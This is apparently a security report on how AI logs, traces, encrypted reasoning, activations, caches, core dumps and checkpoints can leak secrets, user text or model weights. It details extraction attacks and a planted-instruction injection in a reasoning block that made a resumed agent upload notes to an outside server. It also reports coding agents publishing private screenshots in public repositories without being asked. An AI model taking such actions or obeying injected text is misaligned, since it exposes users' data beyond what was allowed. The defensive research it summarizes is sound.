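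Working secrets also vary widely in how much access they give. Demir and colleagues found 119 working GitHub tokens on websites, which together gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token opened 3,496 repositories, while some opened none, so the number of leaked tokens is a poor measure of the possible damage. GitGuardian considers about 10% of valid secrets low-impact, for example because they open only a test environment.

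*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that a vendor's count of leaked secrets is not a complete count, and that finding a credential does not prove that it was live or that anyone exploited it. GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it benefits from alarming totals. Its data also cover everyone from students to banks, not AI companies in particular. Wiz has studied AI companies' leaks separately.

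Leaked credentials are only one way attackers get in. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), Verizon's 2026 report found that attackers increasingly prefer to exploit known software flaws, although stolen passwords remain a significant threat.

### Secrets in agents' own logs

There is no good measurement of how often stored logs and traces contain working credentials. The closest is *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), which describes data from an agent that security testers use to look for weaknesses in computer systems. The agent's maker, Alias Robotics, collects session logs by default, although users can opt out, and gathered 230,935 of them between March 2025 and May 2026.

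A scan of these logs for known credential formats found that users had pasted at least one credential into a prompt in 1,059 sessions (0.46%). Many had pasted a whole block of settings containing several API keys so that the agent could continue a failed run. One GitHub token appeared 1,023 times in three sessions by the same user.

Even a rate below 1% can expose many secrets in a large store. The logs contained 232 different OpenAI project keys from 112 user names. If 8.8% of them worked, as in GitGuardian's MCP files, a thief would get about 20 usable keys of this type alone. This is only an illustration, because Mayoral-Vilches did not test whether any credential was valid. Mayoral-Vilches nevertheless writes in the paper's summary that users "routinely paste live credentials", which the data do not establish, and argues that security teams should run such models on their own premises.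 That would suit Alias Robotics, which makes models for this kind of work.

The 0.46% could be far from the rate in other companies' traces. Security testers handle more credentials than most people, and some they paste may belong to the systems they test. On the other hand, the scan looked for known formats, so it would miss most ordinary passwords. It also counted credentials in prompts, while many of the leaks described earlier came from tool output.

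*SlotGuard* (2026) describes a leaked key that a scan of prompts would miss. The researchers checked their own agent logs and found a key for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service that no user had typed into a prompt. The agent had listed the programs running on the computer, and one program's command line contained the key as a fallback value, so the key entered the transcript with the rest of the list. The researchers note that many scanners would also miss this key because it was inside a longer shell expression.

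Research on ordinary software logs does not show how often stored logs contain credentials. *Towards Secure Logging* (2026) classifies the security mistakes programmers make when they write logging code, including recording passwords and API keys. *Is Your Private Information Logged?* (2026) examines real logs from Android apps, but looks for personal information. El Yadmani and colleagues searched open buckets for ten types of file, mostly scripts and settings files, but not log files. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes that there are no benchmarks for measuring such leaks under realistic development conditions.

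It is unclear whether secrets in traces stay valid longer than secrets in public code. People outside the company are unlikely to find them and send a warning, and GitHub's program for alerting issuers does not cover private trace stores, which would tend to keep them valid longer. But traces record many session tokens that expire within hours or days, like most of those in the tj-actions build logs, while people tend to hardcode keys that they expect to use for years.

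A company could measure this by scanning a random sample of its stored traces for credentials and testing each match with the service that issued it, much as Demir and colleagues did with websites. Cursor searched its stolen traces for credentials after the break-in but has not said how many it found or how many still worked.

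## What do traces reveal about users and about a model's hidden reasoning?

A company that scans its traces for credentials finds only those in text its scanner can read. Traces of reasoning models often also contain hidden reasoning, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google encrypt this text before sending it to the customer's software. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) showed that outsiders could recover it from sessions other people had published. Some of the recovered text contained passwords and API keys.

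### Why encrypted reasoning is in the transcript

Providers hide a model's reasoning partly because competitors could train their own models on it, a practice called distillation. The reasoning can also contain harmful details that the model leaves out of its answer. But the model needs its earlier reasoning when the conversation continues, for example after a tool returns a result.

A provider could keep the reasoning on its own servers, but many API conversations are stateless, meaning the server stores nothing between requests and the customer's program resends the conversation each time. Green (2026), in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, explains that encryption lets the provider leave the reasoning with the customer's program, which can't read or change it but sends it back with the next request. If the program saves the conversation to a session log, the log includes the encrypted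 reasoning. A researcher who publishes the log so that others can check an experiment also publishes that encrypted reasoning.

Providers had not tied each encrypted block to the conversation and account it came from, so someone could reuse a block elsewhere without breaking the encryption. In May 2026, Green, a cryptographer, found that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted blocks from one account in another, and concluded that each company probably used a single key for all customers. In one test, a social security number from the hidden reasoning of one session appeared in the visible output of another account's session. But Green could not get the models to reveal their reasoning when the original instructions told them not to.

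Panfilov and colleagues succeeded because most reasoning blocks also worked with other models from the same provider, and the cheaper models disclosed the blocks' contents more readily. Claude Fable 5 was an exception, since no other Claude model they tested could use its reasoning.

The weakness also let attackers plant instructions. In one experiment, the researchers hid an instruction in a reasoning block of a long research session. When an agent resumed the session, it treated the instruction as its own earlier thinking and uploaded its notes to an outside server after every change.

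### What the published sessions contained

The researchers collected 6,708 public agent sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered 315,320 blocks of reasoning. A language model flagged possible private data, and a second pass removed placeholders, variable names and other false alarms. After this filtering, 1,028 blocks (0.3%) across 328 sessions (4.9%) contained at least one real piece of private data.

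The paper's headline totals of 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal data include those from benchmark sessions, in which agents often handled the details of invented people. The table covers only sessions from real users.

| Type of item | Distinct items | Found only in hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| API keys | 62 | 11 |
| Passwords | 33 | 2 |
| Access tokens | 24 | 3 |
| Private keys | 7 | 0 |
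| Names, postal addresses, emails and other personal data | 204 | 13 |
| File paths, web addresses, identifiers and other items | 374 | 35 |
| Total | 704 | 64 |

Of the 126 credentials, 110 also appeared in the readable part of the session, so a thief could have copied them without decoding anything. The other 16 (13%) appeared only in the hidden reasoning, so a user who checked every readable line would have missed them. Panfilov and colleagues point out that the 110 matter too, because deleting them from the readable text would have left a copy in the reasoning. Users may have deleted some of the 16 from the readable text, and others may have come from the agent's memory of earlier work.

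Asking an agent to clean up a session was a common cause of secrets appearing in its hidden reasoning. The model has to identify the secrets before it can remove them, and it often listed them there. In one session, a coding agent recalled the API keys it had to remove before the user published a repository, which put a new copy of each key in the log.

The researchers could not compare the recovered text with the originals. On 120 programming problems per model, the length of the recovered text usually matched the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported, but text of the right length can still contain errors. The overlap with the readable transcripts is better evidence, because the decoding model is unlikely to have invented 640 items that also appeared elsewhere in the same sessions. This check does not cover the 64 items found only in the reasoning.

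We also don't know how many of the credentials worked. The labeling model had to count any value that looked like a real secret, even if the text described it as revoked, and to treat doubtful cases as real. The 4.9% includes sessions that exposed only a file path and benchmark sessions with invented people, so it is not a rate of credential leaks. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more secrets than published ones, which is plausible, but they did not examine any private logs.

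### How the providers responded

Green reported the problem to OpenAI and Anthropic in May. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation for developers. But after Panfilov and colleagues showed that outsiders could read the reasoning, all the providers acknowledged the report, and by August the attacks no longer worked.

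Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to stricter checks, such as accepting a block only in its original conversation and with the model that produced it. Snyk, a security company that took part in the research, published their summary.

The fix does not help if someone had already decoded a published session and kept the text, so the researchers advise users to treat any secret in a shared session as exposed. Users should also remove reasoning blocks before sharing new sessions, because they cannot read the blocks to redact them. Better encryption cannot hide the reasoning completely, because the model has to read it to continue and someone might still persuade the model to repeat it.

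### What the reasoning gives away about the model

Hidden reasoning is valuable to competitors because it shows a model's steps as well as its answer. The researchers estimated that decoding 10,000 reasoning traces would have cost about $720. Generating the traces was the expensive part, and the original user had already paid for that.

Stolen agent traces can help a competitor distill a model even if every reasoning block is unreadable. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write plausible reasoning from only the prompts, answers and summaries that a provider shows. One of their tests, cited by Panfilov and colleagues, used GPT-5.4 mini's responses to 10,000 prompts. A small open model trained on the reconstructed reasoning scored 76.0% on a set of math problems, compared with 68.4% when trained on the answers alone.

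The recovered text also showed that the summaries can mislead people who use them for debugging. On one competition problem, Claude Opus 4.8 recognized the problem and wrote down the correct answer before attempting a solution. The summary described only a calculation, so an engineer reading it would have thought the model had worked out the answer. Panfilov and colleagues found many unfaithful summaries but did not measure how common they are.

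### Can numbers be turned back into text?

Recording numbers instead of text does not fully avoid these problems, because even a token count can leak a secret if an attacker controls what the model does. Green gave a model a secret, told it never to reveal it, and then had it do a short calculation if a particular bit of the secret was 0 and a long one if it was 1. The visible answer was the same in both cases, but the length of the hidden reasoning revealed the bit, as did the response time. Someone who can only read past token counts on a dashboard cannot set up such a test.

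Activations, the numbers a model computes for each token at each layer, contain far more information. Researchers record them to study how a model works. Because they look nothing like text, a team might assume they are anonymous.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that they generally identify the prompt. Let *r*(*s*; *θ*) be the activations at the last token of prompt *s* in a model with weights *θ*. For two different prompts *s* and *s′*,

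*r*(*s*; *θ*) ≠ *r*(*s′*; *θ*)

with probability one, if the model starts from random weights and training follows the usual methods. The proof uses the fact that activations vary smoothly with the weights. For any two prompts, the weights that would produce identical activations form a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Random starting weights miss this set, and training does not move them onto it. Exceptions are possible, but someone would have to build them deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical vectors. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of real prompts and found no two with the same activations.

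This means there is only one correct prompt to find. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the difficulty is computing it efficiently. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, does this one token at a time. The models they study process text from left to right, so the activations at the first position depend only on the first token. SIPIT runs candidate tokens through the model until the activations match, then moves to the second position with the first token known.

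Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 128,000¹⁰, or 10⁵¹, possible ten-token prompts. SIPIT recovers the prompt one token at a time, so it needs at most 1.28 million attempts (10 × 128,000). It also uses the model's gradients to try promising candidates first, and on average tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token.

SIPIT recovered every token in the tests. On GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, it took an average of 28 seconds per prompt across 100 prompts of 20 tokens. In a test of 50 ten-token prompts on compressed versions of two larger models, it took about 112 seconds per prompt on Mistral-7B and about 549 on Llama-3.1-8B. If the time per token stayed the same, a 1,000-token prompt on Llama would take around 15 hours on one GPU, which is practical for a single valuable prompt but slow for a whole archive.

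To recover the prompt, an attacker needs the model's weights and the activations at every position in one layer. The proof shows that the activations at the last position alone also identify the prompt, but the researchers leave an efficient way to recover it from them for future work.

### Reading the key-value cache

An inference server's key-value cache, which holds intermediate results, carries a similar risk. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) write in *Shadow in the Cache* that operators almost always leave this cache unencrypted, both in storage and when moving it between machines. It can take up many gigabytes, and encrypting it would slow down every reply.

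Their most successful attack also tries candidate tokens on a local copy of the model and looks for a match. The cache from any single layer is enough. The team tested it on 1,000 real chatbot conversations, using seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for an attacker who first calibrated the method by feeding known text to the model. ROUGE-L measures how closely the recovered wording follows the original, from 0 to 1.

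| Stolen numbers | Weights the attacker has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at every position in one layer (GPT-2 Small, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B) | The same model's | All tokens correct |
| Cache from one layer (five models) | The same model's | ROUGE-L of 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Cache from one layer of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | The original model's, before fine-tuning | ROUGE-L of 0.12 to 0.87, depending on the layer |
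| Cache from one layer of LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-7B's, an earlier and separately trained model | ROUGE-L of 0.05 or less |

Calibration makes a large difference. Without it, scores for the five models in the second row ranged from 0.36 to 0.84. The last two rows show that the attack depends on having similar weights, but a company that fine-tunes a public model gets only partial protection from keeping its version secret.

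Luo and colleagues also loaded a stolen cache into the model and asked it to repeat the previous content. The results were less exact but often revealed what the user had been discussing. This method needs the cache from all layers.

Customers may learn some of what a shared cache contains without stealing it. *CachePrune* (2026) describes attacks in which an ordinary customer sends a guess at another user's prompt and measures the response time. A fast reply suggests that the server had already processed the same text. Luo and colleagues consider the attack impractical when the server stores text in blocks of 16 tokens, because the attacker has to guess a whole block at once. The objection is strong for arbitrary text but weaker if the attacker only wants to know which of a few standard documents someone used.

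### Logged activations are user text

A team that records activations at every position should protect them as it would the prompts. If the model is public, anyone who steals the log can download the weights and recover the text. If the model is private, a thief would also need to steal the weights, but an employee or intruder with access to both could recover the text. Like the unlabeled Notion transcripts, a log with the names removed would still contain what people wrote, including any passwords they had pasted.

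The usual safeguards also work poorly on activations. A secret scanner cannot recognize an API key in an array of activations, and redacting the prompt field leaves the array unchanged. If a user asks a company to delete a conversation, the company has to delete the conversation's activations too.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data-protection rules should treat stored activations like the original text. Their experiments support the factual basis for this argument, though it is not a legal ruling. They contrast their view with that of Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who argued in 2024 that a model's weights are not personal data. That opinion was about training data, not the activations a model computes from a user's prompt.

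Embeddings represent a whole passage as a single list of numbers, and companies use them to search for similar texts. Exact recovery of the text is harder to demonstrate from embeddings than from full activations. Earlier methods reconstruct text from embeddings with a specially trained model, but Nikolaou and colleagues describe the results as approximate. An approximate reconstruction may get a long random key wrong and still reveal a medical complaint or a customer's name, so a team can't assume that embeddings are anonymous. If the team needs only a summary, such as one score from a misuse detector, it can store that and discard the activations.

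### Account records taken from Mixpanel

Much of the information telemetry reveals about users can be read without decoding. In November 2025, an intruder exported records about OpenAI's customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company that measured how people used the website for OpenAI's API. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025), hackers got into Mixpanel's systems with a phishing text message. Mixpanel detected the incident on November 8 and gave OpenAI the affected data on November 25.

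OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists the data involved in the incident: names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems, referring websites, and user or organization IDs. The data did not include chats, API requests, passwords or API keys. OpenAI initially described the people affected as API users, but added on December 19 that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help tickets or logged in to the API website.

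OpenAI did not advise customers to replace their keys, since none had leaked. But many people on the list probably had keys, and an attacker could send them a convincing phishing message that quoted their real user ID. OpenAI warned users about this and reminded them that it does not ask for API keys by email, text or chat. It also stopped using Mixpanel.

### Screenshots that agents made public

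Agents can also expose users' data while documenting their own work. Glow's *PixelLeak*, a study from September 2026, found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations in public GitHub repositories. Developers had asked coding agents to change a program's appearance and attach screenshots so that colleagues could check the result. People can upload images to a private code review through GitHub's website, but the agents worked from a command line that did not offer this, so they put the images in public repositories and linked to them.

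Glow, a security company, reproduced the behavior with Claude Code running Opus 5. The developer in the test asked for a new header color in a private Minesweeper project. The agent reasoned that reviewers could not see images stored in the private repository, so it created a public one, although the developer had not asked it to make anything public.

In a real case, an agent at a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees published screenshots of a billing screen showing a utility company's records. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents adopted the workaround within a week and saved it as a skill. They then published over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with descriptions of features that were weeks or months from release.

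The 13,000 figure covers internal images of all kinds, not leaked customer records. Glow sells security software and benefits from attention to such leaks, but its explanation of why companies missed them is convincing. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own account, where a check of the company's repositories would not find them. Secret scanners would not have helped much either, because they search text, and any names or passwords in a screenshot are stored as pixels.

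## Can debugging data contain model weights?

Most debugging records are far too small to hold a model, but some are large enough, and others contain numbers that someone could use to calculate part of the weights. The table ranks the records by how much of a model they can reveal.

| Record | What it can reveal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint kept to debug training | The complete weights | A thief needs all of its files |
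| Full GPU core dump | The share of the weights in one process's GPU memory | Off by default; large models need many GPUs |
| Logged activations | Single layers, by calculation | Requires the exact inputs and outputs of the same layer |
| Full output probabilities | The last layer, apart from an unknown transformation | APIs rarely return them now |
| Metrics, histograms and profiler traces | Architecture and training details | No usable weights |
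| Source map | Program code | No weights |

### Checkpoints from failed training runs

Training a large model can take months, and a hardware fault can stop it at any time. The training program therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a set of files from which it can resume. A checkpoint contains all the model's weights at that moment and usually the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts them. A common setup stores 12 bytes for each weight (also called a parameter), with 4 for the weight itself and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer needs. A checkpoint of a model with 70 billion parameters then takes up 840 GB. A thief who only wanted to run the model could discard the averages and round each weight to 2 bytes, which would reduce this to 140 GB.

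Teams delete most old checkpoints to save space but have good reasons to keep some for debugging. If the model's error suddenly jumps during training, engineers can compare the checkpoints from before and after the jump, or rerun the steps in between. Researchers who notice a model has begun cheating on its training tasks can do the same to find out when the cheating started.

A company knows where it keeps its released models, but it may lose track of checkpoints from abandoned runs if people treat them as leftovers. These copies of the weights may be in an engineer's working folder or with an experiment-tracking service, since some of these services store model files alongside metrics. AI companies publish little about how they handle such copies, so it is unclear how common this is.

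The weights from a failed run can still be valuable. If a hardware fault stops pretraining near the end, the last checkpoint reflects nearly all of that stage, which is the first and usually the longest in training. It mainly lacks the later training that turns the model into an assistant.

### GPU core dumps

An inference server keeps its model mainly in GPU memory, which a host-memory dump leaves out. NVIDIA, whose GPUs run many of the largest models, provides a separate function for dumping GPU memory. The function is off by default, but if an operator sets `CUDA_ENABLE_COREDUMP_ON_EXCEPTION` to 1, the GPU's driver saves a dump file when a program on the GPU fails, for example because it tried to read an invalid memory address. Another setting lets an engineer request a dump from a program that is still running, which helps when the program hangs.

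According to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*, a dump by default includes every memory region that the function can access. One of these is global memory, the GPU's main memory, which holds the weights and normally the key-value cache. A full dump can therefore expose a model together with its users' conversations. Operators can leave out parts of the memory with these settings:

| Setting | What it leaves out | Does that part hold weights? |
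|---|---|---|
| `skip_global_memory` | The GPU's main memory | Yes, nearly all of them |
| `skip_shared_memory` | Fast memory that a group of threads shares | At most the fragments in use |
| `skip_local_memory` | Each thread's private working memory | At most the fragments in use |
| `skip_constbank_memory` | Constants that the program reads | Normally not |
| `skip_nonrelocated_elf_images` | Copies of program code | No |

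NVIDIA describes the first setting inconsistently. According to the debugger's manual, the setting leaves out global memory, but according to the programming reference, it leaves out only global data "that does not belong to any context". An operator who wants to keep weights out of dumps should therefore check the size of a test dump.

vLLM recommends using all five settings, because large models fill almost all of the GPU's memory and a full dump would take up hundreds of gigabytes. It also advises against enabling dumps in production, since the extra error checks can slow programs down. The instructions for hung programs in vLLM's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* use the same five settings. The advice is about size and speed, but following it also keeps the weights out of the file. An engineer who only turns dumps on, without the other settings, gets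 everything.

Other features make a full dump easier to keep and move. NVIDIA lets operators compress it or stream it to another program. vLLM suggests saving dumps to permanent storage, because a failed container's own files disappear with it. Anyone who obtains the file can inspect it on a computer without a GPU. (On GPUs in confidential-computing mode, dumps work only if the operator also turns on a developer mode.)

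For the largest models, a single dump contains only part of the weights. The driver names each file after the machine and process it came from, and serving software commonly runs one process per GPU, each with its own share of the model. If 16 GPUs hold a one-terabyte model, one dump contains about 62.5 GB of weights, or 6% of the total. Depending on how the operator divided the model, this may be a few complete layers or a slice of every layer, and it doesn't work as a model without the rest.

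However, one fault can lead to several dumps. GPUs that work together can often access each other's memory. When one process exits, another that is still using the first one's memory can fail too, which is common while a distributed program shuts down, according to vLLM. If every process has full dumps enabled, a single shutdown might leave several shares of the model in the same folder. Operators also run many copies of a popular model, so dumps from other copies could supply missing shares.

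A thief would still have to find the weights in raw memory, which has no labels for the layers. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann et al., 2024) showed that this is possible by recovering 30 models from main memory and GPU memory with 100% accuracy and running them again in a new process. These were small models for tasks such as recognizing traffic signs and classifying movie reviews. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev et al., 2026), a follow-up on reusing recovered models, states that existing memory forensics recovers weights successfully.

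*GPUBreach* (2026) provides some evidence for language models, although its dumps came from an attack, not from debugging. The attack uses Rowhammer, a hardware weakness that lets a program change bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows. The researchers used it to read another program's memory on the same GPU, and a complete dump took about 90 seconds. They compared simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean and the share of zeros, with those of known models. A fine-tuned version of Llama 2 had a similarity of 0.99 with the original and at most 0.29 with Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. The researchers identified the model's family from the dumped weights but did not rebuild a working model.

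### Calculating a layer from logged activations

Logged activations contain no weights, but under strict conditions someone can calculate weights from them. A linear layer, a basic building block of language models, multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to get its output *y*:

*y* = *Wx*

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and a log shows that the input (1, 1) gave the output (3, 3) and the input (1, 2) gave (4, 6). The first output number is *a* times the first input number plus *b* times the second, so *a* + *b* = 3 and *a* + 2*b* = 4, which gives *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The same steps for the second output number give weights of 0 and 3, so all four of the layer's weights can be recovered from the log.

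With *d* inputs, an attacker needs *d* logged pairs, and no input may be a combination of the others. If the columns of *X* are the inputs and the columns of *Y* are the matching outputs, then *Y* = *WX*, and

*W* = *YX*⁻¹

LLaMA 65B, an open model from 2023, has a width of 8,192. A square layer of that width has about 67 million weights, or 134 MB at two bytes each. One logged input-output pair takes up about 33 KB, so the 8,192 pairs needed to recover the weights take up 268 MB. The layer produces one pair per token, so logs from a few long documents could be enough.

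The log is always larger than the weights it reveals, by a factor of 1 + *d*/*m* for a layer with *d* inputs and *m* outputs. A thief who could take either would therefore take the weights, so recovering weights from logs matters only if a company guards its activation logs less carefully than its weights.

The log must contain the exact input and output of the same layer. Researchers usually record activations at a few points in a model, often between blocks. Each block contains several matrices with nonlinear steps in between, so its input and output do not give a simple set of linear equations. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), a paper on recovering neural networks from their outputs, likewise states that numerical outputs do not reduce exact recovery of a deep network to ordinary linear regression.

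Recovering the weights also requires inputs that vary in every direction. In a toy model from Khilar (2026), *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, a layer had 64 inputs and 2,048 weights, but the data varied in only 8 dimensions. This left 1,792 of the weights (87.5%) undetermined, because changes to them could cancel out and leave every output the same. An attacker could still build a layer that works on similar data, but could not recover the original weights.

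Rounding causes further errors. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, each number can be off by up to 0.4%. Inverting *X* magnifies these errors in directions where the inputs vary little, and the magnified errors can be larger than the weights. More pairs average out some of the error but cannot supply a direction that is missing from the data.

Ordinary sampled logs usually don't meet several of these conditions. They cover a small share of tokens and a few points in the model, and teams often round or average the numbers to save space. Agent traces contain no activations. For most activation logs, the more realistic danger is that someone who already has the weights can recover users' text, as described in the previous section.

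Researchers have recovered larger parts of models, but with much more control than a log provides. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, worked on a type of block that many modern language models use. It contains three matrices:

*y* = *W*ₒ(*σ*(*W*_g *x*) ⊙ (*W*_u *x*))

Here *σ* is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. Shi and Fu could feed any input into the block and read its exact output. They changed the inputs by tiny amounts to measure the output's curvature, which gave candidate directions for the weights in *W*_g. They then compared the outputs for *x* and −*x* to work out the sizes and signs of these weights, and how the other two matrices combine.

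The rebuilt blocks' median error was below 0.001% on six layers of a Qwen model with high-precision arithmetic. In four tests with lower precision, the median error ranged from 0.3% to 4.6%, and none of these tests recovered every stored weight. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) describes a related method for a simpler type of block. That method also requires chosen inputs and raw outputs. A log, however, contains only the inputs that users' text happened to produce, and is very unlikely to include both an input and its exact negative.

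### Recovering the last layer from output probabilities

In 2024, researchers recovered weights from commercial models without any internal records. They used the output probabilities that some APIs returned, which let developers see the probability a model assigned to each token.

A language model's last layer multiplies a hidden state of *h* numbers by a matrix *W* to get a score, or logit, for each of the *l* tokens in its vocabulary. Usually *h* is much smaller than *l*. In LLaMA 65B, for example, *h* is 8,192 and *l* is 32,000. After somewhat more than *h* different prompts, every new list of scores is a weighted sum of earlier ones. Someone who counts the prompts needed to reach that point can learn *h*, the model's width.

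*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) found this number with singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method. The same calculation gave *WG*, the last layer *W* multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix *G*. The attack used only the layer's outputs, which could not fully determine *W* because the layers below could compensate for any change in *G*. An attacker with logged activations can solve for *W* because the log contains both the layer's inputs and its outputs.

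The APIs did not return all the scores. OpenAI's gave log probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but also let customers add a bias *B* to the score of any token. The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a reference token *R*. From the returned log probabilities *y*, they could calculate the difference between the original scores *z*:

*z*ᵢ − *z*_R = *y*ᵢ − *y*_R − *B*

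Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gave the complete list of scores for one prompt.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

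OpenAI had approved the tests, confirmed the widths and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes the same weakness and independently estimates a width of 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

In a large model such as LLaMA 65B, the recovered layer would be only about 0.4% of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences from learning it and no obvious way to extend the attack to the next layer.

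OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the probabilities alone made the attack about ten times as expensive but did not stop it, because an attacker could still find the scores by adjusting the bias until a different token came out on top. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) reports that few APIs returned token probabilities by June 2026.

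Later work has recovered the last layer more precisely and from less information. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives an algorithm that uses the normalization step before the last layer. This step puts the hidden states on or near a sphere, which the last layer stretches into an ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid to the outputs narrows down *G*. Khilar explains that this leaves only a rotation unknown, which no set of outputs can determine.

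Finlayson and colleagues showed that an attacker can approximate a model's last layer from a ranking of all tokens by probability, even without the probabilities themselves. This weakens a defense suggested by Carlini and colleagues, replacing logit bias with a list of tokens the model may not use. An attacker can still recover the full ranking by repeatedly banning the top token and asking again.

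This would take a huge number of queries. One test by Finlayson and colleagues on Pythia 70M, a small open model, used 65,536 rankings of 50,304 tokens each. Collecting them one token at a time would take about 3.3 billion queries. Limiting how much of the ranking an API returns is also an effective defense. With only the top 512 tokens of each ranking, the rebuilt layer was less like the original than the last layer of a separately trained sister model was.

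No one has extended these attacks to an entire commercial model. Khilar argues that the obstacle is a lack of information, because many different lower layers produce exactly the same outputs. The argument uses a toy model, so it does not prove that deeper extraction is impossible for real ones. Shi and Fu note that extending the attacks would require getting an internal block's outputs from the answers an API returns, which nobody knows how to do. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover the weights of attention layers, another part of language models, but it uses a simplified setting and states that the work has no immediate implications.

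A log of a model's full scores is therefore sensitive even if it contains no activations. For a model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an attacker would need at least 8,192 lists of scores. At two bytes per score, these lists would take up 2.1 GB, the same as the last layer itself. A log with only the five most likely tokens at each step would not normally be enough, because the attacker could not go back and push other tokens into the top five.

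### Metrics, histograms and profiler traces

A metric or histogram summarizes many weights in a few numbers, so nobody can rebuild the weights from it. For example, a training dashboard might sort the 67 million weights of the square layer above into 64 ranges and show how many fall into each. Shuffling the weights would ruin the model but leave the 64 counts unchanged.

Summary statistics may still identify a model. *GPUBreach* fingerprinted models using the mean, the spread and the share of zeros in each layer, which are also useful for monitoring training. Someone who saw these figures on a dashboard might be able to tell which open model a company had secretly fine-tuned, although *GPUBreach* calculated them from memory dumps.

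A profiler trace shows which operations a GPU ran and how long each took, so engineers can find what is slowing a model down. If it also includes matrix sizes, it reveals much of the model's architecture. For example, a trace might show three matrices of 8,192 by 28,672 in each of 80 layers. These alone would contain about 56 billion parameters. Companies often keep such details secret, as OpenAI did with the widths of its GPT-3.5 models. These details would also help someone who had stolen the weights work out how to run them.

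### Claude Code's source map

Debugging files can also expose a company's software without exposing its model. Developers usually compress JavaScript programs before publishing them, which makes the code hard to read. A source map links the compressed code to the original so developers can trace an error to the right line.

Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a 59.8 MB source map with version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on March 31, 2026, because of one missing line in a build configuration. The map contained 512,000 lines of readable code in 1,906 files, and copies spread within hours.

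This was only the code that runs on a developer's computer. The Claude models run on servers, so the program does not need their weights. The entire map was also less than half the size of the single 134 MB layer in the activation example.

### Has anyone stolen frontier weights this way?

There is no publicly known case of someone stealing the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) through a dump, a log or a debugging checkpoint. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a company may not notice a theft or may choose not to disclose it. Even an investigation may not establish what happened, as with Microsoft's stolen signing key.

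If someone published weights and claimed they were stolen, outsiders could sometimes test the claim. Finlayson and colleagues found that each model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible token rankings. If an API returns long enough rankings, anyone can check whether the published weights could have produced them. A match is strong evidence that the weights are real.

A mismatch could be misleading if the leaked model was a debugging checkpoint. The researchers changed Pythia 70M by a single training step, and the changed model could no longer produce any of the full rankings they tested. A checkpoint from shortly before the end of training would fail the exact test in the same way, even though it might work almost as well as the released model. The researchers also measured how much of each ranking still fits. This would be more informative, because the result was much higher for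 a nearly identical model than for the others they tested.

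## Can leaked credentials and error messages lead an attacker to model weights?

A log line can contain a credential for the storage where a company keeps its model weights, even though it is too small to contain the weights themselves. Most leaked credentials never lead to weights, though, because whoever finds one still has to get past several obstacles.

### From a key to a weights file

Whether a leaked credential can lead an attacker to model weights depends largely on what it gives access to. An API key for a commercial model lets its holder send prompts and read replies, but the service has no function for downloading the weights. A thief can use the key to run up the owner's bill, as may have happened to some of Braintrust's customers. A token for a private model repository is more dangerous because it is normally used to download files.

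The credential also has to work from where the attacker is. If a company accepts it only from its own network, an outsider first has to take over a machine on that network.

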